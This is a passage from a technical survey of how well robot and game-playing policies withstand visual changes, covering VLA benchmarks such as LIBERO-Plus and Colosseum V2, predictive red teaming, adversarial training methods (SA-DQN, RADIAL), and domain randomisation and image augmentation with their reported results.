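| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Mean drop, in points | – | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

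Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. This ranking depends on how severe each change was, and the severities have no common scale. For example, the camera could move up to twice as far away or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, but there is no way to choose an equally large change of wallpaper. RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, scored within three points of it on every factor, so the extra training made little difference.

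A second camera helped much more. Most of these policies see the scene from a fixed external camera, and some also have one on the arm's wrist. The benchmark moves only the external camera. In these tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with both cameras, and a version without the wrist camera succeeded 16.8% of the time. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external image with a black frame, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. Success fell almost to zero when both images were black. The wrist camera therefore provides information that the change does not affect, like the radar in the crosswalk example.

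The layout factor combines two different changes. Adding objects to the table preserves the task, and it reduced success only slightly for five of the policies. Success fell sharply when the target was moved, which changes the task. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had partly memorized the target's usual position.

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 changed tasks and removed those that all or most of their policies solved, leaving 10,030 in the published benchmark. OpenVLA-OFT scored highest overall among the existing policies on these tasks, at 69.6%. The team then fine-tuned the version of OpenVLA-OFT that uses one network for all tasks on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in changed simulated scenes, which raised its score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, though the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints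 by only 5 degrees. It rose only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changed starting poses, which the new data did not cover.

### Two changes at once

A robot that moves to another room may get a new background, different light and a new camera position on the same day. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with every pair of six factors, running 2,000 trials per condition. If two changes acted independently, each would remove the same share of successes whether or not the other was present. The expected success rate under both would then be

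S₁₂ = S₁ × S₂ / S₀

where S₁ and S₂ are the rates under each change alone. The table uses the clean rate of 97.1% for S₀.

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Expected together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 57.3% | 85.8% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Camera and light | 57.3% | 82.1% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Noise and background | 71.5% | 85.8% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3% | 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |
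| Layout and light | 71.8% | 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

The policy did worse than this calculation predicts on all 15 pairs, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The clearest example is the new background, which lowered performance by about 11 points by itself but by almost 20 when the camera had also moved. Testing factors one at a time would make the new background look nearly harmless. These figures come from one policy, so the size of the extra loss may differ for others, but they agree with what Stone and colleagues found earlier for reinforcement learning.

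### Newer scores and corrupted instructions

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, a VLA that had trained only on standard LIBERO tasks. *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8% for another policy that had not trained on the benchmark's changes. That policy's success rate was 98.5% under new lighting, 84.4% under camera changes and 83.7% under changed starting poses. Camera changes and starting poses are therefore still harder than lighting, but the gap is much smaller than in 2025.

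Comparing these scores is difficult because the released test software has a fault. Clémente and colleagues found that it appends the settings of the scene change to the instruction in 8,493 of the 10,030 tasks. In one camera test, the instruction to put the soup in the basket ends with "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". Most camera and lighting tests therefore garble the instruction as well. When Clémente and colleagues corrected the text, the score of the Fast-WAM policy rose from 51.5% to 70.8%, while that of the NowWAM policy stayed at 86.2%. Their own largest policy, trained by imitation on standard LIBERO demonstrations, rose from 84.1% to 88.0%.

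The fault may also have affected the 2025 results. A policy that can manage without an instruction may still fail when the instruction contains something unfamiliar. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate barely changed on one group of ten tasks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adding a single distracting clause to the instruction reduced the policy's success rate to 0.5% of its clean rate.

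### Colosseum V2: nineteen conditions

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested two imitation policies in a different simulator, on 16 tasks for one robot arm and 12 for two arms. The policies were ACT, a small network trained from scratch, and π0.5, a pretrained VLA. Both received 100 demonstrations per task, all recorded in unchanged scenes.

The benchmark has 19 test conditions, each with 200 episodes per task. Eleven change the scene's appearance through colours, textures, lighting, extra objects or camera position. Four change the instruction, three change the size or starting position of objects, and one applies all these changes at once.

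| | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success rate | 29.2% | 44.5% | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Mean fall under visual changes | 28.6% | 29.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Fall with a reworded instruction | 0.3% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Fall with random starting positions | 21.8% | 40.9% | 12.9% | 51.4% |

The rows are not fully comparable because the clean success rates cover all tasks, while the average drops exclude tasks with a clean success rate below 10%, and because the paper reports some drops in percentage points and others in relative terms.

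Visual changes hurt ACT much more than π0.5. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefits from its pretraining and its much larger image encoder, which has about 400 million parameters to ACT's 11 million. That is plausible, but π0.5 also succeeded less often in clean scenes, so its success rate had less room to fall. Changing the instruction hardly affected ACT, probably because it did not use the text.

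For π0.5 with two arms, success fell relative to the unperturbed success rate by 64% with a reworded instruction, 72% with no instruction, 88% with an instruction for another task and 91% with random words. Only the drop from rewording clearly shows a lack of robustness, because rewording preserves the task. A robot that receives an instruction for another task may be right to stop doing the original one.

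Random starting positions were the most harmful of the three changes to the objects. Making an object larger often helped, since a larger object, such as a bigger banana, is easier to scoop up. The paper's discussion gives no figure for the condition with all changes at once, so LIBERO-Plus is still the better evidence on combinations.

Morgan and colleagues also checked their simulator against a real robot. They trained ACT on five real tasks and ran 20 trials of each under seven conditions. Simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). After they divided each rate by the corresponding clean rate, the simulated and real results differed by 12.3 points on average. The simulator was thus a poor guide to this policy's real success rate but a fair guide to how much a change reduces it.

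### Predicting failures from edited images

Real trials are slow, and building an accurate simulation of a new workplace can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, propose a cheaper method that needs only recorded images and the policy. It has five steps:

1. Choose the factors, such as blue light, a person near the table or a higher table.
2. Take camera images from the start of ordinary episodes and have a generative model edit them to show each factor. For every image the model produces four versions. A vision-language model picks the best, or rejects all four.
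3. Feed the edited images to the policy and record its internal representation of each one. Measure how far this lies from the nearest representations of ordinary training images.
4. Set a threshold on this distance using ordinary images that the policy did not train on. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, choose the threshold so that it flags 35% of these images as unusual.
5. Count how many of the edited images exceed the threshold. If it flags 90 out of 100, the predicted success rate is 10%.

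The method assumes that a policy fails when an image is unlike those it was trained on. Majumdar and colleagues tested this on two diffusion policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations of grasping objects. They compared the predictions with the results of over 500 trials on a real robot under twelve changed conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Chance alone could produce errors of about this size with some 20 trials per condition. The rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

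Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, but a person standing close to the table had almost no effect. The method correctly predicted that the table's height would have the larger effect, which is hard to guess without such a test.

Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue table surface and a different table height. Fine-tuning on this data raised the policy's success rate two- to sevenfold in these conditions, and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no new demonstrations. They compared the fine-tuned policy only with the original, so the gain shows that the extra data helped, but the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions might have helped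 too.

In the edited images, shadows do not move when the lighting changes, and an object added to two camera views may not have the same shape in both. These flaws may not be the main source of error, since predictions from real images of the changed scenes were also off, by 20 and 21 points. However, there were only about 20 real images per condition.

The method cannot detect changes that do not appear in the image, such as an increase in an object's weight. It is also unsuited to deceptive changes. If an attacker erased a pedestrian from a crosswalk, the method would predict no loss, because an image of an empty crosswalk is familiar input for a driving policy.

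### How a test can mislead

Drops in score are uninformative when scores are very low or very high. OpenVLA succeeded in 1.1% of the LIBERO-Plus camera tests, so a harsher camera change could hardly have lowered its score. A test that every policy passes also cannot rank them. Removing easy tasks from LIBERO-Plus avoids the second problem, but it ties the benchmark to the policies of 2025, because the hardest level consists of tasks that none of four chosen policies solved at the time. The policy in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) already solves 56.3% of them.

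An edit can also change the task without anyone noticing. The larger banana made a task easier, but other edits can make one impossible. One test by Chen and colleagues removes details from the instruction but still counts only the original object as a success. If "the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin" becomes "the bowl", a policy can follow the instruction by picking up a different bowl and still fail. An obstruction over 40% of the image may hide the target. Before testing, a person should look at a sample of the changed scenes and judge whether the right action is still clear. In simulation, a motion planner with access to the true state can also check whether the task is still physically possible.

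Finally, a policy can score well without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network that receives the camera image and a task number but never reads an instruction. It succeeded in 92% to 100% of episodes on the four groups of LIBERO tasks, close to the best published results on three of them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes this problem to the design of LIBERO, which evaluates policies on their training tasks with barely visible differences. *MINERVA* (2026) describes even smaller policies, some with only a million parameters, that solve about 95% of the standard tasks without reading instructions. None of them succeeded more than 6.5% of the time under the lighting changes of LIBERO-Plus.

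Fixed starting positions can hide a similar weakness. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, blocks can start anywhere within a range during training, but the official test always puts them in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range, a leading VLA completed an average of 3.14 out of five tasks in a row, compared with 4.17 from the official positions.

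A few control runs can expose such shortcuts. A policy that still succeeds with a black image is not using the camera, and one that still succeeds with a blank instruction is not using the text. Changing the goal is a stricter check. Fei and colleagues tested policies that had looked fairly robust to reworded instructions. When the instruction requested a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In most of the failures they examined, the arm still fetched the original object.

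## Training against small pixel changes

The first methods for training robust policies targeted the norm-bounded attacks of 2017, which make small pixel changes chosen to do the most harm. If this training also protected policies against dim light, a blurred lens and a tilted camera, one method would meet much of a robustness requirement. The evidence comes mostly from small Q-networks trained on Atari games, and most of it predates 2025. In these tests, training against small pixel changes sometimes helped with other changes, sometimes did harm and often made no difference.

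### Attacking the policy while it learns

The simplest form of adversarial training perturbs the observations during training. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that attacks half the training frames. At test time, they attacked the trained policies with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step of the fast gradient sign method and, after each step, brings every pixel back within ε of its original value. They set ε to 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

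An ordinary DQN scored 21 in Pong, the maximum, without an attack and −21, the minimum, under attack. The adversarially trained network scored 10.1 without an attack and still −21 under attack. In Freeway, adversarial training lowered the score without an attack from 34.0 to 25.4, and both networks scored 0 under attack. One likely reason is that a reinforcement learner generates its own training data, so an attack that makes it play badly during training also worsens that data.

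### SA-DQN: a penalty for changing the preferred action

SA-DQN, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed instead, does not attack the agent during play. It adds a penalty to the usual DQN loss:

1. Take a state s from the store of past play and find the preferred action a*, the one with the highest value.
2. Consider the set B(s) of all images in which no pixel differs from s by more than ε. Search it for the image ŝ on which another action beats a* by the most, or comes closest to beating it.
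3. Add the penalty R(s) to the loss and update the network.

R(s) = max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }, with the inner maximum over all ŝ in B(s) and all a ≠ a*

The penalty is positive if any image in B(s) changes the preferred action. Once a* leads by at least the small constant c on every image, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects training. The penalty pushes the policy towards choosing the same action for every image in B(s). When the policy does so, Zhang and colleagues' bound rules out any loss of return.

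Nobody can check every image in B(s), so Zhang and colleagues approximated the search in two ways. PGD finds a harmful image, though perhaps not the worst one. A convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds to compute an upper limit on the true maximum. The relaxation can sometimes prove that no perturbation of up to 1/255 changes the action on a given frame. The proof succeeded for every frame in the Pong and Freeway tests, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. In Freeway, the guarantee came with a lower clean score, 30.0 instead of 34.0.

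### RADIAL: bounds on every action value

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a related method, RADIAL. It computes lower and upper bounds on the value of every action over the whole set B(s), using interval bound propagation, which passes a range through the network instead of a single number. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ from two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. Its output for the true image is 0.4. The lowest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The next layer receives this range, and the process repeats up to the action values. The bounds are valid but often loose, because the calculation lets every unit take its worst value at once, even if no single image could cause that.

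The training loss combines the ordinary loss with an adversarial one:

L = κ L_ordinary + (1 − κ) L_adv

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. For a DQN, with a the action the agent took, the adversarial loss is the average over past experience of

L_adv = Σ D(y) · max(0, Q_upper(y) − Q_lower(a) + ½D(y)), summed over all actions y

D(y) = max(0, Q(a) − Q(y))

The second factor measures how far the range for y overlaps the range for a, plus a safety margin of half the difference between their values. D(y) weights this factor, so an overlap counts in proportion to how much worse y is than a.

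In an invented example, the action values for a car at a crosswalk are 10 for braking, 9.8 for coasting and 6 for driving on. Over the set B(s), these values range from 8 to 12 for braking, 7 to 12 for coasting and 4 to 9 for driving on. Driving on adds 4 × (9 − 8 + 2) = 12 to the RADIAL loss. Coasting overlaps more with braking but adds only 0.2 × (12 − 8 + 0.1) = 0.82, because switching to it would lose only 0.2 in value. The SA-DQN penalty for the same ranges would be 12 − 8 = 4 and would come from coasting, because SA-DQN does not weight actions by how much worse they are. If training narrows the ranges to 9–11 for braking and 5–7 for driving on, driving on no longer adds to the RADIAL loss.

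For PPO, RADIAL applies the usual objective to worst-case action probabilities. It uses the lower bound on an action's probability if the action turned out better than expected, and the upper bound if it turned out worse.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained with perturbations of up to 1/255 and tested with PGD attacks up to five times as large. The table gives average scores over 20 games.

| Game | Training | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
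|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

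Both methods therefore solve the problem they address, and RADIAL trained in about half the time, 17 hours compared with 35. The RADIAL paper states that the method covers only norm-bounded perturbations, and it leaves changes in brightness and contrast to future work. It also warns that terms such as "certified defense" can mislead non-experts.

### Simple transformations that defeat ordinary policies

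Korkmaz (2023) tested changes outside the norm limit by applying six simple transformations, such as blur and small rotations, to the screens of five Atari games. For comparison, Korkmaz also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the policy's preferred action and, unlike the transformations, requires access to the policy. Each result is the normalised impact averaged over 10 runs, where 1 is a total loss.

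The ordinary policies were double DQNs, a variant of the DQN that reduces overestimation of action values. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997 and shifting it by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985, compared with 0.982 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. In Pong, all six transformations had impacts of at least 0.96. Impacts were smaller in other games, such as TimePilot, where they were 0.58 to 0.66 for the transformations and 0.57 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

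Many of the transformed images also looked more like the originals than the attacked images did. In Pong, the perspective change had an LPIPS distance of 0.014 from the true frame, against 0.61 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Blur in BankHeist was an exception, with a distance of 0.167 against 0.066 for the attack. Sun and colleagues dispute that the changes are imperceptible, and found that people can easily see a three-degree rotation in Pong.

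These transformations are far outside the range of changes that SA-DQN and RADIAL train on. Korkmaz changes brightness and contrast by replacing each pixel value x with αx + β. With the values used in Pong, α = 1.7 and β = 40, a pixel at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 becomes 210. That is a change of 110 levels, while the training covered changes of one level. Shifting the image by one pixel can turn a white pixel black at the edge of an object. The certificates for SA-DQN remain valid but do not cover such images.

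### Are adversarially trained policies more fragile?

Korkmaz claims that policies trained by SA-DQN and RADIAL are less robust to these transformations than ordinary policies. The main support comes from experiments that varied the strength of each change. When β was between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained policy lost almost all of its performance (an impact close to 1), while the ordinary policy lost almost none.

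That range starts just above the perturbations used in training. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-DQN's Pong score collapsed somewhere between 3/255 and 5/255, so it makes sense that a policy of this type can fail when every pixel changes by a few levels. It is more surprising that the ordinary policy did not fail. An ordinary DQN is very sensitive to tiny changes chosen to harm it, but it can respond weakly to a different pattern, such as a slight brightening of the whole image. Penalising the worst pattern inside a small set does not ensure a weak response to every pattern outside it.

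Korkmaz's direct comparison at fixed strengths supports the claim much less. The table shows the impact for each training method, where lower is better.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
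| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shifting | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SA-DQN did better than ordinary training in five of the twelve comparisons, worse in four and equally well in three. Its largest disadvantage was 0.038 (about 1.6 points), for compression artefacts in Pong. Its largest advantage was 0.98, in BankHeist, where blur ruined the ordinary policy's performance but barely affected the SA-DQN policy's. RADIAL did not protect against blur in BankHeist, so the benefit did not come from norm-bounded training in general.

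Most of the other entries are close to 1 for all three methods. Korkmaz used perturbation strengths that had already made the ordinary policies fail in the first experiments. An adversarially trained policy can hardly do worse than that, so the table could not have revealed much extra fragility. The experiments with varying strengths are a better test. They show that ordinary training can be more robust to some changes, but given the result for blur, they do not show that it is more robust overall.

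### The spatial-frequency explanation

Korkmaz explains the differences by spatial frequency. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves describe edges and fine texture. If F(u, v) is the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, the energy at frequency f is

E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all u and v whose larger value is f

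Korkmaz compared the energy at different frequencies before and after each change. The Carlini–Wagner attack added energy at high frequencies, compression artefacts removed energy at high frequencies, and changes in brightness, contrast and perspective reduced energy at low frequencies. On this account, training that focuses on high-frequency noise leaves a policy more vulnerable to changes at other frequencies.

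The explanation fits only some of the results. A uniform increase in brightness changes only the image's average, which is the wave of frequency zero, and the adversarially trained policy was more sensitive to it. Blur removes fine detail, so a policy that has learned not to depend on it should lose little, as SA-DQN did in BankHeist. But compression also removes fine detail, and the same policy lost 96% of its possible score under compression artefacts. Rotation, which Korkmaz also classes as a high-frequency change, caused a total collapse in performance.

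Shifting is even harder to explain this way. Moving an image sideways changes where each wave starts but not how strong it is, so E(f) stays the same except for effects at the border. Yet a shift of one or two pixels defeated all the policies in both games. The measurements also describe the images, not the policies. A direct test would add waves of one frequency at a time, with equal energy, and measure how much return each policy loses.

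Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the direction in pixel space that would most quickly move the policy away from its preferred action in each visited state. The method then finds the single direction that best matches these across many states, which shows whether a policy has the same weakness throughout a game. Policies from robust training still had sensitive directions, but these did not overlap with the ones found after standard training and fluctuated much more over time. This supports the idea that robust training replaces some weaknesses with others, but it does not predict whether a change in brightness or a tilted camera will trigger them.

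### The 2025 re-test

Sun and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in 2025 while developing their own attack. They tested four of the transformations on an ordinary DQN, on SA-DQN and on DMBP, which uses a diffusion model to estimate the true observation before the policy acts. They did not test RADIAL. Without any transformation, the DQN scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

| Change | Pong: DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP | Freeway: DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
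|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

When brightness and contrast changed in Pong, SA-DQN still won by a wide margin, while the ordinary DQN lost every point. Korkmaz had found that both policies collapsed completely under this kind of change, and that the adversarially trained policy was more fragile than the ordinary one when only brightness varied. These results may all be correct, because the effect depends on how strong the change is, and Sun and colleagues do not report the strengths they used for brightness, contrast and blur.

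In Freeway, SA-DQN scored lower than the DQN under both rotation and shifting. Part of that gap may not be due to these changes, since Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN scored only 30.0 in Freeway on clean images. If the re-tested network had the same clean score, it kept 80% of that score under shifting, slightly more than the DQN's 76%, but 70% under rotation, compared with the DQN's 78%.

The two studies agree on the direction of the effect only for blur. SA-DQN scored higher than ordinary training in all four blur comparisons, though by only one point in the Pong re-test. Three games are too few to establish a general rule. The re-test also reports no variation between runs for almost all the DQN and SA-DQN scores, which suggests that every run played out identically. If so, each score describes a single playthrough by one trained network, and another training seed might reverse a difference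 of two or three points.

DMBP did best in all eight cases, using a diffusion model trained only on clean images. For larger rotations and shifts in Pong, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned that model on randomly rotated and shifted images. DMBP then scored 20 on the rotations and 18.8 on the shifts.

### New levels, other policies

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested a different kind of change, unfamiliar game levels. They trained PPO policies on 200 levels of three ProcGen games, which have computer-generated levels, and tested them on new ones. In Fruitbot, ordinary PPO and RADIAL both scored 26.1 on the new levels without an attack. Under an attack of 5/255, PPO fell to 8.5 and RADIAL stayed at 25.8. Without an attack, both scored about 6.7 on new CoinRun levels, while on new Jumper levels RADIAL scored 3.9 and PPO scored 4.2. Training against pixel noise thus protected the policies from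 noise on unfamiliar levels, but it did not improve their scores on those levels without an attack.

Methods designed for visual changes also transfer unevenly. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several of them on simulated tasks for a robot hand. PIE-G, which uses a pretrained image encoder, had losses that grew only modestly as colour changes and moving backgrounds became harder, but sharply as the camera moved further. SRM directly addresses Korkmaz's explanation by training on images from which it removes random frequency bands. It had the smallest losses under easy colour and camera changes, but deteriorated sharply when the camera changes became harder. Two other methods, VRL3 and CURL, failed almost completely under colour changes but kept more of their performance when the camera moved.

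Large policies trained by imitation can have similar gaps. On LIBERO-Plus, π0 performed far better under sensor noise than with a moved camera. It had not been trained against that noise, however, so the result does not test SA-DQN or RADIAL.

SA-DQN and RADIAL are still reasonable choices when a policy must withstand an attacker who can make small pixel changes. For changes in brightness, blur or camera position, a builder has to compare the resulting policy with an ordinarily trained one at several strengths of each change, measuring each policy's score relative to its score on clean observations. In principle, both methods could also be used against changes other than small pixel changes. Oikarinen and colleagues note that existing techniques could extend their bounds to rotations and changes in colour or brightness, which would mean replacing B(s) with the set of images that these changes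 can produce.

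## Training on varied scenes

SA-DQN and RADIAL prepare a policy for every pixel change up to a small limit. Training on many different scenes is a simpler way to prepare it for changes such as dusk or a new tablecloth. A simulator can render these scenes, or a program can alter ordinary images, for example by blurring them or blending them with other pictures. This usually helps with changes that resemble the ones in training, and sometimes with others. It can also slightly reduce performance in clean scenes or make steering less steady, and strong image changes can keep a policy from learning much if every training image contains them.

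### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the appearance of a simulated scene at random during training:

1. Choose the factors to vary, such as the table's texture or the direction of the light, and a range of values for each.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a value for every factor and render the scene with those values.
3. Let the policy act in this scene, or record a demonstration in it, and update the policy on the result.
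4. Draw new values for the next episode.

The policy learns to maximize its average return over the training distribution D, so a rare condition such as fog has little influence on what it learns. A developer who needs a minimum success rate in fog can make fog more common in training than it is outdoors.

The objective does not cover scenes outside D. Training on many tables is meant to make the network rely on what they have in common, such as the shape of the object to grasp, so that it can handle a new table the same way. How well this works depends heavily on which factors the training scenes vary. In the fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus, success rose steeply under camera changes, which the training scenes covered closely, but only a little under changed starting poses, which they did not include.

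### Imitation and reinforcement learning in the same scenes

Either kind of learning can use randomised scenes. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two using OpenVLA and a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a yellow plate. Each training episode used one of 16 objects, one of 16 table surfaces and random positions within a rectangle.

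One copy of OpenVLA learned by imitation from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion planner. Using more demonstrations, up to 64,000, did not improve performance further. The other copy trained on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO, receiving a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate. The PPO training took about 42 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

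The visual tests either used a new table or blended a texture into the image at 30% (weak) or 50% (strong). The texture covered either the objects and the arm or the whole image, and its crop changed at every step. Other tests changed the object, the starting positions or the arm's pose, or moved the object during the episode. The results table shows success rates averaged over three training seeds, and retention relative to training conditions.

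| Test | Imitation | PPO | Imitation: retention | PPO: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Weak texture on objects and arm | 71.9% | 83.3% | 92% | 89% |
| Strong texture on objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
| Weak texture on whole image | 70.8% | 85.4% | 91% | 91% |
| Strong texture on whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
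| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| Object and plate outside the usual area | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the episode | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning greatly improves the execution of movements but only matches imitation on visual changes. The two methods do match in the share of training performance they retained, which averaged 82% for both over the five visual tests. In absolute terms, PPO, the reinforcement learning method, scored 7 to 16 points higher in all five, but it already led by 16 points in training conditions.

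Their explanation is that neither method makes a policy more robust to visual changes than the random tables already do. During PPO training, the arm moved through a wider range of positions and grasps than in the planner's demonstrations, and the policy learned to recover from failed grasps. But the training used the same 16 tables, so it did not similarly widen the range of surfaces the policy saw. The study did not include a policy trained at only one table, so it does not show how much the variety of tables helped.

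The result also differs from RIPT-VLA's, where adding reinforcement learning after imitation made almost no difference on LIBERO-Plus, even for changed starting poses, possibly because scenes in standard LIBERO tasks vary very little and practice there provides less new experience. The two studies also used different algorithms and starting policies.

### Image augmentation

Image augmentation alters images after the camera or simulator has produced them. It needs no control over the scene, so it also works on recordings from a real robot. For each training example, the program draws a random transformation τ, replaces the observation o with τ(o), and keeps the recorded action and reward.

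Common transformations in visual reinforcement learning include:

- *Random shift*, which adds a border of a few pixels and crops the image back to its original size at a random position.
- *Random overlay*, which blends in an unrelated photograph õ: τ(o) = (1 − δ)o + δõ. With δ = 0.5, a pixel of brightness 200 and a photograph pixel of 40 give 120.
- *Random convolution*, which passes the image through a small random filter and mainly changes its colours and textures.

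Keeping the recorded action is correct only if the change is task-preserving. Mirroring a road image, for example, turns a left bend into a right bend but leaves the recorded steering command pointing left. A simulator avoids this problem because it can move an object, render the new scene and calculate the correct action for it. Simple image operations also can't show the side of an object that the camera didn't capture, and they don't move shadows when they change the light.

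An augmentation that hides important content can make a policy overcautious. In the crosswalk example, where a pedestrian is present 10% of the time, suppose an augmentation erases pedestrians from some training images and leaves no sign that they were there. By the earlier calculation, a car trained by reinforcement learning should brake at every crosswalk once the augmentation erases more than about 9% of pedestrians, because the stored penalties still include collisions with the erased pedestrians.

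An imitation learner that chooses the most common action would instead keep driving. Even if the augmentation erased every pedestrian, only 10% of the apparently empty crosswalks would be labeled "brake". The training data record how often the expert braked but not how bad a collision would be.

### From image filters to weather

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) used two systems in simulated driving to test whether image filters that take little compute can prepare a policy for real changes in the weather. They collected image perturbations from the literature, discarded those that made the road unrecognizable or took too long to compute, and kept 32, including noise, blur, changed colours and black patches.

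The first system, SegFormer, labels every pixel of an image as road, vehicle or another class, and a separate driving system can use these labels. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, divided by the total area they cover, then averaged over classes. Lambertenghi and colleagues fine-tuned SegFormer for one pass over perturbed images of an additional scene, with each filter at full strength. On a different scene, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog, from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain and from 0.663 to 0.718 in clear weather.

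The second system, DAVE-2, is a policy that learns steering and throttle by imitation. It drove on two new roads while the simulator applied the filters to its camera images at five strengths. At each moment, a conventional controller that knew the true course of the road recorded the steering and throttle it would have applied. DAVE-2 then trained for one pass on these recordings. Because DAVE-2 had been driving, the data included situations caused by its own mistakes, which helps against the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues described.

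The next table shows how often the car completed the test roads and how much it jittered on the roads it completed. Jitter measures how quickly the car drifted sideways in its lane.

| Simulated weather | Success before | Success after | Jitter before | Jitter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Dark sky | 5% | 85% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
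| Moonlight | 21% | 78% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Starlight | 21% | 78% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

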